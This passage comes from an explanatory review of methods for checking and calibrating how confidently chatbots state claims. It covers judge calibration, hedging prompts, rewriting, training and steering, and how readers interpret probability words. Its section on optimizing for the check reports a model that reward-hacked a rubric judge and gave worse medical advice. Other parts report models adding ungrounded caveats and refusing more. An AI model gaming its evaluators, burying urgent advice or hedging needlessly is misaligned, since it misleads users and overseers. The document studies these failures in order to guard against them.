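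To set the cutoffs, the developer runs the judge on answers whose correctness is already known. For each candidate setting, they count the verdicts and the errors among them, then use a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to find the highest plausible error rate. They pick the setting that yields the most verdicts while keeping this bound within the limit. If 20 of 300 verdicts were wrong, the observed error rate would be 6.7% and the bound just under 10%. Even with no errors, supporting a limit of 5% would take at least 59 verdicts.

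Badshah and colleagues tested four small judge models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every case, but under strict limits the models judged few answers. With a limit of 5%, they judged at most 21% of answers, and at most 2% on two harder sets. With a limit of 20%, they judged between 14% and 100%, depending on the model and the questions.

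Web searches accounted for much of that coverage. On one hard set with a 20% limit, one judge covered 5% of answers using only its own knowledge and 74% with searches. Asking it to reconsider its verdict without new evidence raised coverage only to 7%.

The guarantee holds only if the answers used to set the cutoffs are a random sample of the kind the judge will later see. Changing the task, judge or answering model requires a new calibration, so a company that updates its chatbot often could have to recalibrate often. Search results also change over time, but the error rates stayed within their limits when the researchers repeated the searches on two of the sets about three months later.

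The formula is valid for cutoffs fixed in advance, but the method searches through many combinations of cutoffs and keeps the most favorable one. Correcting for this search restores the guarantee but greatly reduces coverage. With a limit of 10%, one judge's coverage fell from 63% to 1% on one set and from 87% to zero on another. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too cautious and use the uncorrected version for their main results, so those results are good experimental evidence but don't have the full mathematical guarantee.

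The larger problem for a certainty check is that the limit applies to all wrong verdicts together. If 10% of a chatbot's claims are unjustified and a judge passes every claim, only 10% of its verdicts are wrong. With enough calibration data, the judge could therefore meet a 15% limit without catching any unjustified claims. A developer would need separate limits for missed errors and false alarms, and probably for high-stakes topics such as drug doses, because a low average can hide a high error rate in a small group of claims.

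## What happens to an answer when hedging is required or added?

When a claim fails the check, a second model can rewrite it. A developer can also try to prevent failures by instructing the original model to hedge from the start, training it to match its wording to its confidence, or adjusting its internal activity as it writes. All of these methods can also change parts of the answer other than the hedges.

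### Telling the model to hedge

The easiest way to require hedging is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues tested the kind of instruction a legal department might request. They told models to avoid definitive claims and to use words such as "may", "might" and "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, answered 40 general questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without the instruction. GPT-4o then compared each pair of answers and rated how thoroughly they covered the topic.

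The instruction lowered the average rating by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. GPT-4o preferred the answer written without the instruction in 95% of Llama's pairs and all of Qwen's.

The instruction didn't limit the length or detail of the answers. Hedging may not be the specific cause of the loss, since telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" lowered its rating by 40% and banning commas lowered it by 71%. The researchers think that training models to follow instructions ties their helpfulness to a narrow set of templates, and that a model gives a much thinner answer when it can't use them. Versions of the same models without that training showed no systematic loss from bans on words and punctuation.

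The hedging result comes from two small, old models, so the loss could be smaller in current ones. Size alone may not reduce the loss, though, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model lost more than its 8-billion-parameter model under the word and punctuation bans (35% against 26%).

The instruction would be a bad way to enforce calibrated language even if it had no other drawbacks, because it applies to every claim. A model that followed it would write that antibiotics "may not" cure a cold.

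### A loss that is easy to miss

A developer who scores hedged answers one at a time might not notice that they contain less. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge Llama's answers under the word and punctuation bans, the average loss was 23.4% when it compared both answers but 3.5% when it scored each answer alone. A short answer can be accurate and well written, so a judge has little basis for marking it down without the longer one for comparison.

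Some of this difference probably comes from the prompts. The side-by-side prompt listed comprehensiveness and usefulness as criteria and included an instruction to be discriminating, while the single-answer prompt also listed clarity, which a short answer can do well on. But the loss was real, since ten people comparing the answers blind rated Llama's comprehensiveness 27% lower under the bans. Anyone adding a hedging instruction to a product should therefore compare answers with and without it side by side.

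### Writing first and hedging afterwards

The same researchers found that models could avoid much of the loss by first writing without the restriction and then rewriting the result to meet it. The table shows how much of the original length each model kept.

| Model | Restriction in the first prompt | Write freely, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
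| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

This is encouraging for a check that rewrites answers, but the test used ten questions and two restrictions, a ban on commas and a ban on the word "the", neither of which involves hedging. It also measured length rather than content. The rewriting prompt explicitly told the model to stay comprehensive, which the first prompt did not, so some of the recovery may be due to that instruction.

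A check's task is easier than the models' task in this test because it doesn't require rewriting the whole answer. If only the sentence about Friday fails, the sentences about antibiotics and honey can stay unchanged.

The rewriting model needs information about how strong the hedge should be. *MetaFaith* tested a prompt that had models answer and then revise their own wording, with no outside measure of confidence. Compared with a simple request to hedge, this prompt raised the average cMFG score (the faithfulness score that weights all confidence levels equally) by 0.04 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini. The score changed little for two Llama models and fell from 0.58 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B.

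### Rewriting to a target

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), which Yeh and colleagues introduced in May 2026, gives the rewriting model a target. It first estimates confidence in the answer. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times and another model groups the answers by meaning. The confidence, μ, is the share of answers in the largest group, and RALC rewrites the first answer in that group.

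The next step corrects this figure, because models are often consistently wrong. RALC uses Platt scaling, a standard method for converting a score into a better-calibrated probability:

μ′ = σ(*w* · logit(μ) + *b*)

Here logit(μ) = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) turns a probability into a number that can take any value, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns the result back into a probability. The developer finds *w* and *b* by fitting the formula to questions with known answers. If *w* is 1 and *b* is 0, the confidence doesn't change. A negative *b* lowers every score, and a *w* between 0 and 1 pulls the scores closer together.

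RALC then looks for hedges of matching strength in a list prepared in advance. Yeh and colleagues built the list by having a model put each hedge into 20 sentences. Three small models then each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. RALC picks the 30 hedges with average scores closest to the target, then narrows them to the five with the most similar spread of scores. A language model receives the original answer and these five hedges and rewrites the answer without changing its meaning. The three small models then score the new wording to check whether it reached the target.

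Suppose 16 of the model's 20 answers to the question about eye drops are "three months". The table shows how RALC processes the claim, using invented numbers for *w* (0.8), *b* (−0.9) and the wording scores.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "The drops keep for three months after opening." (decisiveness 0.95) |
| Estimate confidence | μ = 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Correct it | logit(0.80) = 1.39, and σ(0.8 × 1.39 − 0.9) = 0.55 |
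| Retrieve hedges | "may", "could", "it is possible that" |
| Rewrite | "The drops may keep for three months after opening." |
| Score again | Decisiveness 0.57, close to the target of 0.55 |

With a margin of 0.2, the original claim fails the check because its decisiveness is 0.40 above the corrected confidence. The rewritten claim passes, but it still gives three months instead of the correct 28 days because the rewriting model has instructions to preserve the meaning. A user could easily read "may keep for three months" as permission to use the drops for that long. For a claim like this, replacing the figure with advice to check the leaflet would be safer than any hedge.

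### How well the rewriting works

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models, with answers of at most one sentence. They used 30% of each dataset to fit the correction and the rest to test it. The table shows calibration error averaged over the five models. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right.

| Questions | Original answers | Model asked to hedge | RALC |
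|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A plain request to hedge barely reduced calibration error on two of the three datasets, while RALC cut the error by 45% to 59%. RALC's wording became only a little better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. Rescaling can't improve this separation, so RALC's wording can be only about as informative as the confidence signal behind it.

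Rewriting can reduce calibration error without making confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. RALC can also take its starting confidence from how certain the original answer sounded. On SQuAD, this signal was no better than chance, and the AUROC was still 0.49 after rewriting. The calibration error still fell by 43%, which can happen when every answer gets about the same hedge, as with the system that attached 60% confidence to everything.

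The correction also worked on datasets it wasn't fitted to, though sometimes less well. On SQuAD, a correction fitted to MMLU reduced the error by 31%, compared with 59% for one fitted to SQuAD itself. On TruthfulQA, the correction fitted to SQuAD did slightly better than TruthfulQA's own (50% against 45%). The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so a correction fitted to one at least shifted confidence in the right direction on the others. On a subject where a model's confidence is already justified, such as settled medicine, the same correction could add unwarranted hedges.

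RALC followed its targets closely, with a correlation above 0.9 between the target confidence and the score of the rewritten answer. When the researchers removed the list of hedges and gave the rewriting model only the target distribution, it preserved the content of the answers equally well but followed the targets much less closely.

However, the same three small models scored both the hedges for the list and the finished answers, so part of that correlation shows only that their scoring is consistent. An earlier comparison found that their scores match people's fairly well on short hedged answers, but Yeh and colleagues didn't ask people to read the rewritten ones. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because each question takes 20 answers, a grouping step, a rewrite and nine scores for the new wording. They name the computation needed for sampling as a limitation and suggest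 looking for a signal that takes less and works as well.

### Better instructions

A check would have less to correct if the model's wording already matched its confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to achieve this with prompts alone. A language model writes instructions that describe the answering model as very good at sensing its own confidence and give example hedges for different confidence levels. The developer adds these instructions to every conversation. Unlike the legal-style instruction, they call for only as much hedging as the model's confidence requires.

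These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to hedge 83% of the time.

Much of the gain may come from showing the model examples of hedges. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with prompts that covered only hedging, and 0.75 with prompts that also described the model as good at judging its confidence. The hedging-only prompts therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

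The prompts' effect on the rest of the answer is less clear. The 2025 paper reports that accuracy stayed about the same as with the simple request, but Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that the method reduces accuracy. The 2025 tests capped answers at 250 tokens and didn't measure comprehensiveness, so they can't show whether these prompts avoid the kind of loss that the legal-style instruction caused in longer answers.

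### Training a model on its own hedged answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that trains a model to hedge its own answers. The model first answers thousands of questions. A program then identifies the claims in each answer, estimates the model's confidence in each claim from its other answers to the same question, and picks a hedge from a fixed table. For example, a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 gets "likely". Another model works the hedge into the sentence, and the original model trains on the finished answers. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the hedges are meant to match the model's confidence, not the truth.

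The training raised the cMFG score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on the questions about obscure facts. Simply asking the same model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The trained model also improved on two other sets of factual questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. Creating the training data took 15 hours and the training about 2.5 hours on one high-end chip, so the method takes little compute for anyone who can modify the model.

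Despite the high score, the wording has a serious problem. In the table of hedges, a confidence of 0.1 or less becomes "impossible", and the next level up becomes "almost impossible". The trained model used one of these two in 54% of its test answers. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, for example, it might reply that it is almost impossible that a certain person did. This answer gets a good faithfulness score because the model's confidence is low and the wording expresses a low probability. But a model that gives a different name each time has no evidence against any of them, so "I don't know" would be more accurate and more useful. A developer who used this method would need to change the hedges for the lowest confidence levels.

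Eikema and colleagues also tested only short factual questions, and they point out that a trained model can still be confidently wrong. If it gives the same false answer every time, the method teaches it to call that answer "certain".

### Steering the model as it writes

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed a model's internal activity instead of retraining the model. They compared its activity on questions it answered with a lot of expressed doubt and with very little. They call the direction given by the average difference the verbal uncertainty feature. Adding this feature made the model sound less sure, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

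The system applies the change only when it predicts a hallucination. The size of the change depends on the gap between the semantic entropy of the model's answers, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the doubt the model expresses. The change is large when the answers vary widely but sound certain, and the system makes no change when the model already expresses enough doubt.

This reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average across several small and medium-sized models. The table shows what happened to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

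| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | Almost none | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 10 percentage points, but hedged errors rose by only about 3. Most of the improvement came from refusals, not the more nuanced doubt that was intended. On one dataset, the share of questions that Mistral 7B refused rose from 15% to 44%. Some correct answers were also lost.

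Pushing Llama's activity in a random direction also reduced confident errors, from 32.4% to 28.0%. Steering with the verbal uncertainty feature clearly reduced them more, but some of that reduction seems to come simply from disturbing the model. Like probes, steering requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Combining training with rewriting

Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to give a number for its confidence in each sentence, then use a second model to turn the numbers into hedges. They kept the steps separate partly because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, tends to make outputs more alike. Faithfulness scores don't penalize repetition, so a model trained directly on hedged wording could end up using the same few hedges everywhere.

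During training, the model writes several answers to a question and earns a reward when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives each claim. It also predicts how good that match will be. If an answer has above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies its advantage on that measure by 1 + *Z*, where:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If the prediction is exactly right, *Z* is 1 and the advantage is doubled. This addition improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate test, people preferred the finished wording to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

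The main advantage for a developer is that the repeated sampling happens during training. The trained model can then state its confidence as it answers, and a rewriting step can use those numbers without asking the question 20 more times. The developer can also change the style of the hedges for a different audience without retraining the model.

### What a check still adds

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning improves the average answer, but 50 of OLMo2 13B's 932 test answers still had a faithfulness score below 0.5 after training. "Very likely" and "certain" were more than twice as common in those 50 answers as in the model's answers overall. A check could look for such cases before they reach the user, but it would need its own estimate of confidence because it could not rely on the answer's wording.

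MetaFaith, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and steering are all designed to match an answer's wording to the model's own confidence, so none of them would correct an error the model makes consistently. A check can also compare claims with a source, such as the leaflet that comes with eye drops.

Once a model hedges reasonably well, false alarms will make up a larger share of the check's flags. It then probably makes sense to stop checking every sentence against the model's own confidence and concentrate on claims that the check can compare with a source or that could do serious harm if wrong.

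Rewritten answers need checking too. Scoring the new sentence will show whether the hedge is strong enough, but not whether the rewrite dropped a detail or changed a dose. A developer can guard against these errors by letting the rewriting model change only the flagged sentence and then comparing the two versions.

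## Does enforcement produce caveats that carry no information?

A hedge helps a reader judge a claim only if it appears more often on wrong claims than on right ones. If "probably" appears equally often on both, a reader who sees it learns nothing about whether the claim is right.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and a careful check leaves hedges on 90% of the wrong claims and 30% of the right ones. The developer then makes the check stricter, and the rates rise to 95% for wrong claims and 85% for right ones. The table shows the result per 1,000 claims.

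| | Careful check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims with a hedge (of 200) | 180 | 190 |
| Right claims with a hedge (of 800) | 240 | 680 |
| Share of hedged claims that are wrong | 43% | 22% |
| Share of unhedged claims that are wrong | 3% | 8% |

The strict check adds hedges to 10 more wrong claims and 440 more right ones. Hedged claims are then wrong 22% of the time, barely more often than the average claim. Unhedged claims are still wrong less often than average, but their number falls from 580 to 130.

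The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that a hedged claim is wrong = odds that any claim is wrong × (hedge rate on wrong claims / hedge rate on right claims)

Here the starting odds are 1 to 4. The careful check multiplies them by 3, and the strict check by only 1.12. Entropy also measures the loss. On average, the careful check's wording removes about 25% of a reader's uncertainty about whether a claim is right, and the strict check's wording removes about 2%.

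Flagging more claims would not usually do this much damage by itself. If the confidence scores follow two bell curves, as in the earlier examples, flagging 95% of wrong claims instead of 90% would raise the share of right claims flagged from 30% to about 44%, and about 35% of hedged claims would be wrong. For the share of right claims flagged to reach 85%, something else has to add hedges regardless of the scores, such as a rewriting model that hedges whole answers or a judge that rewards caution in general.

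### How much current hedges tell a reader

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured the hedges that models use without being asked. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that didn't name its subject. A question about Geronimo, for example, became a question about "this chief".

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC of the wording was only 0.56. When the models answered an incomplete question instead of asking for the missing detail, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumption in just 5.7% of answers.

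Hedges can be even less informative on specialist subjects. *MRI-Eval* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.50 for hedging in four models' 5,460 answers to questions about MRI physics and scanners.

A check could help by adding caveats to more of the wrong answers, but it could also make caveats so common that they no longer distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and a share *h* carries a caveat, at most *e*/*h* of the caveated answers can be wrong, even if every wrong answer has a caveat.

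Safety caveats are already close to this point. Sadi and colleagues also asked harmless questions about dangers, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. Between 90% and 99% of the answers included a safety caveat, depending on how the user described themselves. A caveat this common may be good advice about the danger, but it could hardly help a reader find errors. If 20% of answers were wrong and 90% had a caveat, at most 22% of the answers with a caveat could be wrong.

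Hedges based on a weak confidence signal also carry little information. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied an AI that placed puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. They considered a rule that would make the AI hedge whenever its stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were unusually spread out. Across three models, the rule would add hedges to 57% to 68% of wrong moves but also to 41% to 48% of right ones.

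In their user study, 69% of the moves that a similar rule hedged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People who saw these hedges said they would accept 50% of wrong moves and 60% of right ones. When the researchers used the same wording but hedged only wrong moves, people said they would accept 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, so the difference came from where the hedges appeared.

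### Models that write for a critic

The clearest evidence that a demand for rigor can produce empty caveats is a study Liao and colleagues published in October 2026. They had 12 models, eight of them versions of GPT, revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. Each model saw only the paragraph, a note on where it came from, and a request to make it hold up under peer review.

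The researchers counted what they call ungrounded qualifications, which are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support from the material the model received. Such a sentence might say that the results don't establish something, raise a limitation that the source doesn't contain, or confine a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled the sentences. In a test with planted sentences, it correctly identified 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and mislabeled 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations as ungrounded qualifications.

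The original paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o's revisions had 0.02, Claude Opus 5.5's and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's each had 0.05, GPT-5.5's had 0.29 and GPT-6 Astra's had 0.94. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, meaning it wrote that a claim didn't hold or that nobody had shown it.

The rate of ungrounded qualifications depended heavily on the request. None of the 12 models added any when the researchers asked only for polishing. The table shows the rates per 100 words for three requests that asked for more than polishing.

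| Request | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it hold up under peer review | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The last request is close to the instruction a rewriting model would get from a certainty check. It halved GPT-6 Astra's rate compared with the request about peer review but did not lower GPT-5.5's, so a developer can't rely on careful wording alone.

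The strongest trigger was a request to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking the models to maximize the paper's chances of acceptance had much less effect, although the stakes were the same. The models apparently responded more to expected criticism than to the stakes.

A check that returns answers with a list of objections could therefore cause the problem it is meant to prevent. In another experiment, the models wrote a critical review of each paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Some extra caution was inevitable because the models could not run new experiments, so they could often answer a criticism only by qualifying or dropping a claim.

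### Corrections and padding

An ungrounded qualification can still be right, since the model saw only one paragraph and the authors may have overstated their results. Two PhD students therefore took the revisions the model wrote when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns and compared them with the full papers.

Both students agreed that GPT-6 Astra retracted 18 of the claims they examined. They both judged 13 of these retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and none of the 18 involved a claim that both students found the paper supported. GPT-6 Astra was sometimes too cautious. One paper's readability scores confirmed that one journal's summaries simplified their material more than others did, but the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

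The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. The redundant qualifications were true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the original paragraph had already limited the claim.

This is another reason for a certainty check to correct an overstated claim rather than add qualifications to it. Adding "This prediction should not be interpreted as a guarantee" would make the answer longer and leave the prediction about Friday unchanged.

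### When the judge rewards caution

Liao and colleagues then had two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score the paragraphs from 1 to 10. Revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored higher than polished versions for all four writing models. GPT-6 Astra's overall score, for example, rose by 1.22 points.

To test whether the qualifications themselves raised the scores, the researchers had another model delete only the qualifications from 144 revisions. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points on average and soundness scores by 1.12. Scores fell further when the model deleted more words, so some of the drop may reflect lost content.

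Four senior PhD students read 20 paragraphs, half in the polished version and half in the cautious version. On seven-point scales, they rated the cautious versions 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for effort. They also rated how certain the author seemed, giving the cautious versions 3.38 out of 5 and the polished versions 4.35. The AI reviewers, by contrast, had rated GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions as clearer.

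If a judge model that approves rewritten answers scores qualified text higher, a developer who adjusts the rewriting model to pass more often will get more qualifications, whether or not readers need them. The problem is worse because a judge's "overstated" labels can be unreliable, as discussed earlier, so many of the rewrites may have been unnecessary.

The study doesn't show how such caveats affect people who need advice. All the texts came from computer science papers, and the readers were specialists who answered every comprehension question correctly for both the polished and the cautious versions. A patient might find the extra qualifications much more confusing, or might need a caveat that a specialist would consider redundant. The readers also made no decisions, and the two versions differed in more than their qualifications.

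### Optimizing for the check

A model can learn to satisfy a check while giving worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical advice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. A judge compared each answer with a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria the answer met.

After training, the model's score for covering criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, which measured whether the answer got the important decision right for the user. The answers became four times as long. In one case, the advice to call emergency services first came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

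The researchers found the reason by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The model could therefore make up for missing the main decision by adding material nobody had asked for.

Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore the doctors' score. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers' full method also gave each group a condition that canceled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

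A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model's answers could win under its list of criteria but lose when similar judges compared them without the list. Precision, relevance and conciseness could all get worse because the list didn't cover them.

Neither study trained models to hedge, but a certainty check could create the same incentive, since a model can pass the basic rule by hedging everything. Adding points for good hedges to points for correct content would not help much, because a model could offset a low score on one with a high score on the other. It seems safer to pass an answer only if no claim is too strong, every hedge has a reason, and the main advice is easy to find.

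Companies' annual reports are a human parallel. American companies must describe their risks in these reports, and courts and regulators assess whether the descriptions are adequate. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the reports became longer and more repetitive between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and less specific detail.

*Generic Risk Factors* (2018), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, quotes research which found that courts and regulators were less likely to find fault with longer and more generic descriptions of risk. This may be one reason companies write them. The finding is a correlation, and companies had other reasons to write more, but a check that accepts generic warnings gives writers little reason to be specific.

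### Keeping objections away from the writer

A developer might try to prevent empty caveats by banning them. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tested this on 25 short drafts about business projects. GPT-6.1 Sol expanded each draft into a report of about 500 words, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash counted the defensive claims in the report and the facts in it that the draft didn't support.

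| Method | Defensive claims | Unsupported facts | Claims from the drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| Instruction to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The ban removed most of the defensive claims but introduced 51 unsupported facts. It also sometimes changed the form of a caveat without removing it. One draft set a target for reducing processing time. The plain report added that delivering the technology would not prove the project had met its objectives. Under the ban, the model wrote instead that the company should assess delivery against operational improvements, with employee readiness as an essential part. The new sentence contains no denial, but it still responds to an objection that was not in the draft, and it introduces employee readiness as a new subject.

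Chang's alternative divides the work among three agents, each with its own context. A reviewer lists possible questions about the draft. A filter estimates how likely an ordinary, knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or challenge each point, and keeps the point only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The writer sees the draft and the remaining points, with instructions not to go beyond the evidence or weaken other claims.

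The separation matters because a model may use anything in its input. In an earlier trial, Chang gave the writer all the concerns with their estimated probabilities and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. A concern with a 10% probability still appeared in the report.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the writer that it didn't need to consider doubts or claims missing from the draft, worked slightly better than the three agents. It left 1 defensive claim and kept 96% of the draft's claims. That instruction suits a task where the draft already contains everything the report should say. A certainty check sometimes has to introduce a doubt that the answer lacks, such as the doubt about Friday, so it would still need a way to choose which doubts the writer sees.

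The results are promising but preliminary. Chang used 25 drafts of one kind, and a single model assessed the reports, with no human readers to confirm its counts. A certainty check could give the rewriting model only the flagged sentence, the reason for the flag and the evidence, leaving out the objections that the check considered and rejected.

### The opposite pressure

Human raters tend to prefer confident answers, and developers often train chatbots with reward models, programs that learn people's preferences and score answers in their place. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

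Language models used as judges can have the same bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges marked down expressions of uncertainty. However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges favored vague statements more than people did. A judge with both biases would mark down "I don't know when your symptoms started" and favor "Recovery depends on many factors", although only the first identifies the missing information.

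A developer can't expect a bias toward confidence to cancel a bias toward caution. Both affect right and wrong claims alike, so combining them changes how many hedges appear without improving where they appear. The better test is whether a judge ranks answers in the order that Fein and colleagues propose:

1. a right answer stated directly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
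4. a wrong answer stated directly

A developer can write all four versions for a set of questions with known answers and check how often the judge ranks them correctly. A judge that always prefers hedges will rank the second version above the first, and one that always prefers confidence will rank the fourth above the third.

### How to measure boilerplate

Counting hedges is easy but doesn't show whether they are useful. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined eight online questionnaires that tell companies which parts of the European Union's AI law apply to them. A program searched 48 reports generated by the questionnaires for 213 hedging terms from the CoNLL-2010 competition. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one of these terms, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text.

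That figure warrants a closer look, since legal advice often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. The researchers' more serious criticism is that the reports often failed to separate doubt about missing facts from conditions in the law itself. The researchers recommend stating the current conclusion, naming the missing fact and explaining how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

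The most direct test is to measure how often the model hedges right claims and wrong claims, before and after the check is added. The developer needs questions with known answers to sort the claims. With a sample of 100 right claims and 100 wrong ones, each measured rate will usually be within 10 percentage points of its true value. If the check raises both rates by similar amounts, it is mostly adding boilerplate. The developer should also calculate the rates separately for high-stakes topics such as medicines.

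A second measure is the share of caveats that have a source. Liao and colleagues' method for papers would also work for answers based on documents, with a judge looking for each limitation in the text. In other answers, the source could be a low confidence score for the claim being qualified or a detail missing from the user's question. The check already has this information when it flags a claim, so it can record the reason and remove any caveat the rewriting model added without one.

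A program can also measure how specific a caveat is. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016) introduced a computed score for the specificity of a company's risk disclosures. A similar program could count the names, dates and amounts in a chatbot's caveats, although a specific caveat can still be irrelevant. The table applies these ideas to the prediction about Friday.

| Caveat | Source | What the user learns |
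|---|---|---|
| "Everyone is different." | None | Almost nothing |
| "You may be better by Friday." | Low confidence in the claim | The prediction is doubtful |
| "If your cold started yesterday, Friday is probably too soon." | The start date is missing | Which fact matters and how it changes the answer |

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule, from a specification for how AI models should behave, that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The rule suggests a final test, in which a reviewer deletes a caveat and asks whether the user would then have reason to act differently. Without the third caveat in the table, a user whose cold started yesterday might book a trip for Friday, but deleting "Everyone is different" would not change what the user does.

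## How do people understand uncertainty from doctors and leaflets?

Medicine has used standard terms for uncertainty for decades, and researchers have tested how patients interpret them. In 1998, the European Commission suggested five terms for how often a medicine causes a side effect, from "very common" to "very rare". "Common" means 1% to 10% of people who take the medicine get the side effect, but most readers don't know that.

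An output check that turns a confidence of 0.55 into "may" has the same problem, because the word is useful only if readers take it to mean roughly 0.55.

### What "common" and "rare" convey

Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, gave 120 people who were taking statins after a heart attack or heart surgery a written statement about one side effect. Some read that constipation was "common", and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. The first group put the risk at 34.2% on average and the second at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, those who read that it was "rare" put the risk at 18% on average, and those who read that it affected 0.04% of patients put it at 2.1%. People given percentages made much more accurate estimates, but their average for pancreatitis was still about 50 times too high.

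*Communicating risk of medication side effects* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2003) describes two earlier experiments in which the same researchers compared the official words with numbers among the general public. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of probability words in health, published between 1967 and 2020. It pools ordinary readers' estimates for the most studied words.

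| Word | Official meaning | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% |
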